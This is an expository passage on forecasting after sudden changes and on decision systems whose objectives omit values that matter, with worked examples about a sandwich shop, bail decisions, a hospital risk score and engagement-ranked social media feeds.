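A simpler approach is to discard old data at a steady rate, whether or not anything has changed. Suppose the shop forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of daily sales over the last n days. Random variation adds σ²/n to the squared error of this forecast, so a long window is better while conditions are stable. If sales drop by Δ and k of the n days are at the new level, the forecast is too high by Δ(1 − k/n), so a short window recovers sooner.

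| | 5-day window | 50-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in stable conditions | 120 | 102 |
| Excess forecast one day after a drop of 40 | 32 | 39 |
| Excess forecast five days after the drop | 0 | 36 |
| Total squared error added by the drop | 3,520 | about 27,500 |

The 50-day window saves 18 units of squared error a day, but each drop of 40 costs it about 24,000 more than the 5-day window. It needs about 1,330 stable days to make up the difference. If the drops are only 10, it needs 83. When changes of size Δ happen every T days, the best window is roughly

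$$n \approx \frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{3T}$$

With one change a year, this gives 8 days for drops of 40 and 33 days for drops of 10. The shop can estimate σ from its records, but if it has seen only one or two changes, it can only guess Δ and T.

Exponential forgetting gives older days gradually less weight instead of cutting them off sharply. If each day counts for 95% as much as the day after it, the average is about as noisy as a 39-day window. A drop causes about a quarter less squared error than with that window, because the most recent days have the largest weights. But the old level affects the weighted average for longer, which still contains about 14% of the gap between the old and new levels after 39 days, when the window no longer includes any days from before the drop.

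### Intervals that widen after misses

Conformal inference builds prediction intervals from a model's past errors and works with any forecasting model. The shop finds the size that 90% of its past errors did not exceed, then extends the interval that far above and below the next forecast. If the days are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference to the probabilities, the intervals will contain about 90% of outcomes. After conditions change, new errors can be much larger than the old ones, which makes the intervals too narrow.

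Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by adjusting the miss rate that they use to calculate the interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and err is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. The symbol γ is a step size here, unrelated to the false-alarm interval above. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows the next interval slightly. In the table below, the shop's model keeps forecasting 100 after sales drop to about 60. The table uses γ = 0.05 and a fixed list of past errors with a standard deviation of 10.

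| Day after the drop | α_t | Interval | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 84 to 116 | 62 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 81 to 119 | 57 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 74 to 126 | 60 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unlimited | 63 | Hit |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | 58 | Hit |

When α_t is negative, the method gives an interval that includes every possible value. Here that lasts seven days, until enough hits have raised α_t to zero. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, α_t would become negative only after 23 misses in a row. In practice the shop would add the new errors to its list, and the intervals would become wide but finite. The forecast at their centre would still be 100, because the method adjusts only the interval. Gibbs and Candès point out that short intervals depend on a good model, and advise refitting the model on recent data.

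What the method does guarantee is its long-run miss rate. For any sequence of outcomes, however conditions change, the average over T forecasts satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds because α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is unlimited and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. But the guarantee is weak at first. With a step size of 0.005 and a target of 10%, the miss rate could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 forecasts, and is guaranteed to be within 2 percentage points of the target only after about 10,000. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many days, not to any particular day. A useless system that gave an unlimited interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would meet the target exactly.

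In tests, the method did better than the guarantee requires. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 shares and measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days. The adaptive intervals performed well for all 12. Ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed in the four cases the paper highlights, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. In a second test, on county votes in the 2020 presidential election, ordinary intervals lost coverage whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed near 90%.

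A 500-day average can hide several weeks of poor coverage. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, simulated sudden changes, and coverage failed at each of the larger ones. After the mean moved by 4 standard deviations, coverage for forecasts one step ahead took 102 steps to return to 89%. But they averaged coverage over the most recent 100 steps, so each early miss counted for 100 steps, and the intervals may have recovered much sooner. Coverage generally dropped more for forecasts further ahead, because the method can't adjust for a miss until the outcome arrives.

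Brief changes can end before the method has adapted, which may be why it barely helped with the short transitions in the traffic study described earlier.

A larger step size speeds up the response to a change but makes the intervals worse when nothing changes. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations of stable conditions, a score that combines interval width and misses got 7% worse when the step size rose from 0.001 to 0.128. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version of the method that adapts to the size of the changes without knowing that size in advance.

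Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that part of this loss is unavoidable. Even perfect 90% intervals miss a random number of times. Over 1,000 independent days, the number of misses has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 9.5. A method that must keep the count closer to 100 than that has to make its intervals too wide after more misses than expected and too narrow after fewer. Gui and colleagues prove that coverage in stable conditions gets worse if the permitted gap between the average miss rate and its target shrinks faster than 1/√T. The gap in the guarantee above shrinks like 1/T, which is fast enough to cause this. For a looser limit, they describe a method that uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the count of misses is about to break the limit.

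### Training for the worst case

The methods so far respond to a change after it happens. Distributionally robust training tries to prepare a model in advance. Engineers choose a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and look for the parameters θ with the lowest loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; E_Q\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

In the most common version, the set consists of groups within the training data, and the model minimises its loss on whichever group it predicts worst.

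Suppose the office near the shop closes on 10% of days, and the shop can't predict which ones. Sales average 100 when the office is open and 60 when it is closed, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Ordinary training gives a forecast of 96, the overall average. Worst-case training gives 80, which is 20 away from the average for each kind of day.

| Forecast | Mean squared error with the usual mix of days | Mean squared error if the office closes for good |
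|---|---|---|
| 96 (average loss) | 244 | 1,396 |
| 80 (worst-case loss) | 500 | 500 |

If nothing changes, the robust forecast has about twice the error. It has the lower expected squared error only if the chance that the office has closed for good is above 22%. The formula does not include this probability, because it gives every distribution in the set equal importance.

Training for the worst-performing group lowers average accuracy much less when one model can predict every group well. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in accuracy on the worst group, with high average accuracy, on one language task and two image tasks. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, which brings the training loss close to zero for every group and leaves worst-case training almost nothing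 to reduce. The gains therefore appeared only when they limited how closely the networks fit the data, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters more than usual.

The choice of distributions matters as much as the training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that including implausible ones makes models overly pessimistic. It adds that if one group's labels are much noisier than the others', the model may overfit the noise in that group. Worst-case training over recorded groups can't prepare a model for conditions that appear in none of them.

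### Pretrained models that adapt to their input

Some pretrained models adapt to new data through in-context learning, which uses examples in the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, can do this when the relationship they are learning changes partway through the input.

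Researchers trained transformers on sequences of 30 input–output pairs. One linear rule produced the early pairs and another produced the rest, with the switch at a random point between positions 10 and 20. They then tested the models on 5,000 sequences that all switched after position 12. The best possible forecaster that isn't given the switch position keeps a probability for each candidate position and uses those probabilities to average the forecasts, much as Adams and MacKay's algorithm does. A transformer given only the range of possible positions came close to this forecaster's accuracy. In a second experiment, where each value depended on the one before, a transformer given no information about the switch position also came close.

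Every model's error rose sharply at the switch. Models that weren't given the date of the switch kept applying the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times those of a forecaster with no data. The model given the date in advance avoided this, but it could do no better than the forecaster with no data because it had not yet seen any examples of the new rule. A model given the date one step later caught up immediately, while the others needed several more observations.

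The uninformed models could learn when to expect a change because their training sequences always switched in the same range. Real forecasters lack this advantage. Dudley and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate the ideal average to any accuracy, but in their construction the number of attention heads (the parts that look up earlier positions) grows with the number of candidate dates. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) prove that a gated form of attention has advantages over the standard linear form when relationships vary over time.

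Dudley and colleagues then gave a pretrained model, TabPFN, the dates of real changes as an extra input. For infectious diseases in Thailand between 1980 and 2021, they used the dates of government policy changes. The average error fell by about 25% for the forecasts that the change affected most, which were three-step forecasts that began shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage faded once the model had data from the new period. The inputs to every version, including the one without dates, also indicated whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases.

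In the financial test, the models predicted the next day's federal funds rate and the next day's level of the S&P 500 share index, although the abstract calls this volatility forecasting. Adding the number of business days to or from the nearest US Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement reduced the error for both. The paper shows these gains only in a bar chart, without percentages. It compares versions of the same model, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat a forecast that repeats today's value.

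These gains came from knowing the date of a change, so they aren't evidence that the model can detect one. The approach is useful for scheduled events such as elections, new laws and policy announcements. It could have helped with the 1984 British law that allowed interest on bank deposits, but not with an unannounced shock.

TabPFN also did well after a break, apparently without being given the break's date. *Forecasting Food Inflation in Real Time with Tabular Foundation Models* tested several models on US food prices from December 2023 to December 2025, after a price shock. TabPFN explained 69% of the variance, while the other models, which extrapolated past trends, all did worse than a constant forecast at the period's average. The result is promising but covers only one series over 25 months.

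### Shocks that look like lasting changes

All these methods, except worst-case training and the use of dates known in advance, need outcomes from after the break. A shop gets those outcomes the same evening. A bank that forecasts defaults on five-year loans may wait years to find out that borrowers have changed, and it will make many more loans in the meantime.

Data from after the break can also fit both a temporary shock and a lasting change. Suppose that half of all sharp drops in sales are permanent and the other half last 1 to 14 days, with each length equally likely. On the first day of a drop, the chance that it is permanent is 50%. If sales are still low on day 10, the chance has risen to 74%, because most temporary drops would have ended by then. It reaches 100% only on day 15.

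No analysis of the sales figures can speed this up, because the first ten days look the same in both cases. A method that adapts quickly will be right about tomorrow but may be badly wrong about next month, when the office could be full again. A slow method has the opposite problem. The shop could find out on the first day by phoning the office to ask when the staff will be back.

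## Decisions that depend on values the objective leaves out

The shop can phone the office every morning, forecast its sandwich sales perfectly and still make a bad decision if its objective leaves out something that matters. Economists call the missing value an omitted payoff.

### A perfect forecast and a bad plan

Suppose the shop has ten hours of staff time a day to divide between baking, x₁, and cleaning, x₂. The true value of a day's plan is

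$$V = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = 10$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra hour on a task is worth less than the hour before. A planning system predicts exactly how many buns each hour of baking will produce, but its objective counts only buns, so it keeps moving staff from cleaning to baking for as long as it runs.

| Hours baking | Hours cleaning | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
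| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to five hours of baking, each hour moved from cleaning to baking adds more value than it removes. After that, each further hour still raises the number of buns but lowers the true value. At nine hours the value is back where it started, and as cleaning approaches zero it falls without limit. A weak optimiser that stopped at six hours would look like a success, but a stronger one with the same objective would keep cutting cleaning until it ruined the shop.

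The problem might not show up in past records. If the staff had never baked for more than five hours, more baking would go with a better day in every record, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that the number of buns was a good proxy for value. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem to principal–agent models in economics, in which one person designs incentives for another whose actions they can only partly observe.

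### When an omission becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this happens in general. Their model describes the state of the world, s, by L quantities, and people's utility U(s) rises with each one. Resources are limited, so C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each quantity. Every quantity has a minimum. The system's fixed objective rises with some of the quantities but leaves out at least one, and the system raises this objective as far as the constraint allows.

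If the world settles into a final state, every quantity the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise a quantity the objective includes. The outcome may still be tolerable if those minimums are tolerable.

Their main theorem says when it won't be. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted quantity can fall far enough. This is true if and only if, for every u, the set

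$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \;\text{ and }\; U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns are the usual reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a quantity's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

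The set is compact if each sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as its quantity grows, if U and C are both sums with one separate term per quantity, and if another unit always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources. In the shop, the sensitivities are 1/x₁ and 1/x₂.

Many situations do not meet these conditions. If a day's value were x₁ + x₂, every plan would be worth 10 and leaving out cleaning would do no harm. If dirty ovens baked fewer buns, the system would schedule some cleaning to bake more buns. A legal minimum of two hours' cleaning would keep the value at 2.77 or more. The theorem also describes only the end point of optimisation, which a weak system may never get near.

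Even the example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) involves a limited loss. The paper describes a recommender whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so their highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the objective counts only the first two, weighted equally, and the others can't go below zero, the total ends at 14.1, which is 29% below the best. The review summary on NeurIPS's page for the paper was positive overall but raised doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

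### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The best-known study of these decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), covers a period when state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The study trained a model to predict that risk and simulated what would happen if the model chose whom to jail. In the main simulation, with the same number of people in jail, failures to appear in court (which the paper calls "crime") fell by up to 24.7%. With no change in failures to appear, the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9%.

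Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the simulation assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. To check this assumption, the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and had the model pick more of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. Because all of these defendants had been free, their real behaviour was on record. The model's choices again led to less crime than the strict judges' choices.

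A judge might knowingly accept more missed court dates to serve another goal, in which case the simulated gain would not be real. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore tested other goals judges might have, including preventing violence and racial equality. Although the model had learned only from missed court dates, its choices also reduced re-arrests in every category of crime, including violent crime. When the researchers required it to release every racial group at the same rate, it still reduced missed court dates by about 23%.

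These tests are good evidence against the two explanations they cover, but they can't detect goals that aren't recorded in court data. If a judge released a woman because she had a small child at home, the data would show only that the judge released a high-risk defendant.

A hidden goal doesn't necessarily deserve a place in the objective. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the same near-random assignment to estimate the average risk of each racial group in New York. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, and found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race to guess at risk.

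### Hip replacements for people who may die soon

Even the decision to carry an umbrella depends partly on how much the walker minds getting wet. Otherwise, the walker needs little more than a forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain. *Prediction Policy Problems*, a 2015 paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, argues that many policy decisions also depend mainly on a forecast.

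The main example in that paper is surgery to replace a hip or knee. Recovery is painful and takes months, so a patient who dies soon after the operation goes through most of the pain and gets little of the benefit. The researchers predicted deaths from the records of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They estimated that operating on other eligible patients instead of the 10% with the highest predicted risk of death would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

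The forecast does not include pain. Suppose the operation would relieve 6 units of pain a year for a patient who can expect two good years after recovery, and 1 unit a year for a patient who can expect ten. The first patient would gain 12 units and the second 10, but a ranking by survival puts the second patient first. In the study, records of earlier treatment for joint pain, such as physiotherapy and injections, showed no sign that the riskiest patients needed the operation more. That is some reassurance, but treatment is only a proxy for pain, and frail patients might be in more pain and still get fewer injections.

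Forecasts of death are also less certain than the word "futile" implies. Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), describe a study of all Medicare patients in which fewer than 10% of those who died within a year had a predicted risk of dying above 50%. Autor's considerations for spending on the dying include how much care comforts them and the living, which a mortality forecast doesn't measure.

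### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

A clear measured case of an omitted value comes from American hospitals, which use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined about 100,000 yearly scores from one widely used algorithm. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically. Doctors considered whether the programme would help patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

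The algorithm did not use race as an input. It forecast each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its predictions were good by the usual test, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more chronic illnesses, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Care for Black patients costs an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, and to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and more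 cost records would improve its cost predictions without correcting this.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

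They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. This might matter to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, though such programmes don't reduce costs overall.

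*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

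The 84% figure probably overstates the benefit of the new target, because the index includes predicted health and the researchers measured the remaining bias by health. The number of diagnosed chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so barriers to care that lower costs can lower this count too. Blood tests avoid part of this problem, but only for patients who get them.

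### The case against decisions based on individual predictions

Some critics think such failures are a reason to give up the whole approach. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They call this predictive optimization. The bail model and the health algorithm both fit the definition, but a bun forecast doesn't because it isn't about an individual.

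In a hypothetical example, a state abolishes the minimum driving age and instead gives licences to people with a low predicted risk of an accident. Officials expect 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more licensed teenagers. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the system disadvantages poorer applicants. Families can't plan because nobody knows when a child will qualify. Rejected applicants can't appeal effectively because no one can explain the decision to them. The system's objective counts accidents but none of these harms.

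The paper makes seven objections to systems of this kind:

- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
- The quantity predicted may differ from the one that matters.
- The people the system meets may differ from those in its training data.
- Individual lives are hard to predict with any method.
- Accuracy may differ between groups in ways that technical changes can't repair.
- A proper right of appeal uses up much of the money that automation saves.
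- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The first objection undermines the idea of the umbrella decision, in which a forecast is enough to identify the best action. Suppose extra care would cut one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 80% to 78% and another's from 40% to 20%. Ranking patients by risk would put the first ahead, although the second would benefit ten times as much. Wang and colleagues write that they found no real umbrella decisions, even among the examples in *Prediction Policy Problems*.

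"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 articles and reports on systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. It takes eight important systems as case studies and finds at least partial evidence for all seven of its objections in each. It concludes that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, whereas critics currently have to prove harm. The case studies show that the objections apply to real systems. But the researchers chose those systems for their importance and drew the objections from past controversies, so the sample can't show how often predictive systems do more harm than the procedures they replace.

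Defenders reply that human deciders also have unwritten goals, which vary from person to person, and the bail evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues partly agree, describing human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and noting that it doesn't require anyone to state goals. Written rules have faults too, since officials seldom define a rule's purpose precisely or test whether the rule achieves it. But Wang and colleagues argue that officials could test rules if they chose to, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

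*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) separates society's goals from the private goals of whoever designs the algorithm. In its model, algorithms lead to less discrimination than human decisions do if designers have to disclose them fully. Most commercial systems are secret and so do not meet that condition.

The health algorithm gives some support to both sides. Its target was explicit, so outsiders could identify the fault once they had access, and the manufacturer could correct most of it by changing one variable, which no one can do with the habits of a thousand doctors. But the same mistake had affected millions of patients, whereas a thousand doctors would probably have made different mistakes. Doctors could overrule some of the scores, but they would have needed to know what the scores left out.

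A ban on predictions would be too broad, since the judges' decisions in the bail simulation were worse than the algorithm's on every goal the researchers could measure. Wang and colleagues have a stronger case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. The developer chooses the target and holds the data, so it can check for omitted values far more easily than the people it scores.

### Unmeasured, disputed and untradeable values

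Whether a value can be added to an objective depends on why it is missing. Pain after a hip replacement is missing because insurers record bills but not pain. Hospitals could ask patients to rate their pain before and after surgery, and a model could learn to predict the change. More data help in this case, but only if they include measurements of pain.

Other values are missing because people disagree about them. Suppose two officials accept that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. One thinks a missed court date is four times as bad as jailing someone who would have appeared, and the other thinks the two are equally bad. If p is the chance of missing court and r is how many times worse a missed date is, the best choice is jail when

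$$r\,p > 1-p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

One official would jail any defendant with a risk above 20%, and another only those above 50%. They disagree about a defendant whose risk falls between the two even if they agree on every fact, so more data can't settle the disagreement. A legislature or a court can settle it by setting the threshold. An engineer who sets it without asking them is making a political decision.

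People also refuse to trade some values for any amount of others. Many would say that a court must not jail a person it knows to be innocent, however many crimes this would prevent. A weighted sum can't express such a rule unless the possible gains are limited. If each wrongful imprisonment has a weight of 1,000, a gain of 1,001 elsewhere is enough to justify one, and a larger weight only increases the gain required.

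Some philosophers also argue that certain goods have no common scale. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in law may find neither better, and still find neither better after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made law the better choice. A system that gives each option a single score has to treat one as better or both as equal, so it can't represent this person's view.

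A single decision can involve all of these. The health programme measured need poorly. People can reasonably disagree about whether to put the sickest patients first or those who would benefit most, and many would reject racial discrimination no matter how much it saved.

### Changing the target or adding limits

Changing the quantity a model is trained to predict is the remedy with the best evidence, which comes from the health algorithm. Developers can do this without changing the inputs or the training method. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* suggests that developers of hospital models ask, before training, whether the quantity they plan to predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The remedy works only if someone has recorded a better quantity or is willing to start recording one.

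A constraint requires less knowledge. If the shop's system must leave at least three hours for cleaning, it chooses seven hours of baking, and the day's value is 3.04 instead of falling without limit. Any minimum between one and nine hours leaves the shop better off than at the start, so the manager doesn't need to know the exact value of cleaning. In the bail simulation, requiring equal release rates made the reduction in crime smaller by less than two percentage points. Constraints also suit rules that people won't trade away. But someone has to think of the omitted value before setting a limit for it.

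A more general constraint would stop the system from changing anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted quantities stay fixed, and the objective reflects how people value the included ones, every gain in the objective also benefits people. They accept that this is hard when the omitted quantities are many and unknown. The constraint can also rule out useful changes. The shop's ten hours are all in use, so if cleaning can't change, baking can't either, and the shop stays at 2.20 when it could reach 3.22.

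### Using several objectives

Designers can also count every value they know of, but the formula that combines the values matters as much as the list. If the shop's system maximises 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, it counts cleaning but still assigns all ten hours to baking, because each hour of baking adds more to the total than an hour of cleaning. If it maximises 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂, it assigns six hours to baking and four to cleaning, which is close to the best plan. With logarithms, any weight on baking between 0.1 and 0.9 gives a plan at least as good as the starting one. In this example, leaving out diminishing returns does far more damage than an error in the weights.

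When people dispute the weights, a system can present options instead of choosing one. It discards any plan that another plan beats on one objective and at least matches on the others, and a person chooses from the rest, called the Pareto frontier. Many plans may remain. In the shop, every plan that uses all ten hours is on the frontier, including the one with six minutes of cleaning.

### Learning the objective from people

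If people can't write down what they value, a system might infer it from their choices, their corrections or their answers to comparisons. A common method assumes that someone chooses option A over option B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

If people pick A over B 73% of the time, the estimated difference in value is 1. With enough comparisons, a computer can estimate a value for every option, including combinations of goods that nobody has priced.

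Choices reflect beliefs and mistakes as well as values. Suppose one judge jails defendants above a 20% risk and estimates risk correctly. Another means to jail only those above 50% but overestimates, so that a true risk of 20% looks like 50%. Both make the same decisions, so past decisions alone could not show which judge has which values. Asking each judge to estimate some defendants' risks would quickly tell them apart. A model trained on past bail decisions would also copy the racial bias that Arnold and colleagues found, as if judges had reason to want it.

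*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general fault as predicting one thing while hoping for another. A model that imitates a radiologist learns the diagnoses she makes in the moment, while the hospital wants the judgment she would reach on reflection. The paper argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states from their behaviour, which requires a psychological theory of how the two are related.

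People can also correct an objective as they see its results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the system doesn't waste resources and people regularly reset its objective to the quantities they currently care about most, which are those with the highest sensitivity. In the shop, the manager would tell the system to increase baking at first, then stop it at five hours, when the two sensitivities are equal. If people also hold the omitted quantities fixed between updates, and each time let the system trade the most sensitive quantity against the least sensitive, the process converges to the best possible state.

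The guarantee requires people to notice what is being lost and act before the system has gone too far. A manager who checks the shop every hour can see that the ovens are dirty, but one who sees only the daily bun count would find it higher each time and have no reason to intervene.

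## Engagement as a stand-in for what users value

A company that runs a feed has records of every click, reply and pause, but very few of whether people were glad to have seen a post. Its ranking objective therefore uses engagement as a proxy for what users value.

People may reply to a post to thank its author or to tell the author off. Suppose two posts each get replies from 2% of the people who see them, but the replies are mostly friendly on one and mostly furious on the other. With the reply weight of 13.5 that X released in 2023, replies would add 0.27 points to each post's score. More data on whether people reply would make the 2% figure more precise but wouldn't show which replies were angry. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) reports that posts about political opponents tend to get more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, though the data are correlational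 and predate the 2020 election.

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. This is often true. For example, someone who watches every video about sourdough probably likes sourdough. But people also do things they wish they hadn't.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

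Their model gives each user two selves. After each post, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post while it is still interested, and it remains interested after each post with probability q. For each post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

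A session then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

$$E[\text{posts viewed}] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[\text{benefit}] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

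The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. The table uses W = 1 and q = 0.8. The third column holds v at 2, while the last column assumes that more moreish posts are also better, with v = 2 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness p | Posts viewed | Benefit if v stays the same | Benefit if v rises with p |
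|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

If v stays the same, raising moreishness (p) makes sessions longer and the user worse off until p = 0.83, where sessions peak at ten posts and the user's benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the benefit is always zero at the point where sessions are longest. If the platform raises p any further, its most engaged user suddenly quits, even though every earlier increase had lengthened sessions and looked like a success.

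Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If p is zero and better posts raise q from 0.8 to 0.875, the user again views eight posts, but the benefit is 8 instead of 2. The platform can't tell these two changes apart by session length, which is the same in both cases. Making posts less moreish doesn't always help the user either. In the last column, the user is best off at p = 0.5, because up to that point the extra enjoyment outweighs the wasted time.

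The platform in this model tries to make users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour. A browser plug-in that re-sorted the feed using the same data would fail in the same way. However, the model counts only the reflective self's preferences as real, which is an ethical choice. It also assumes that people open the app deliberately, when many do so out of habit. If this assumption roughly holds, how often people come back is a better indicator of the benefit to them than how long they stay.

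*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment that supports this distinction. When recommendations matched what people actually wanted rather than what they ideally wanted, people were more likely to choose them and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

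### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a real ranking system gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

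Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side.

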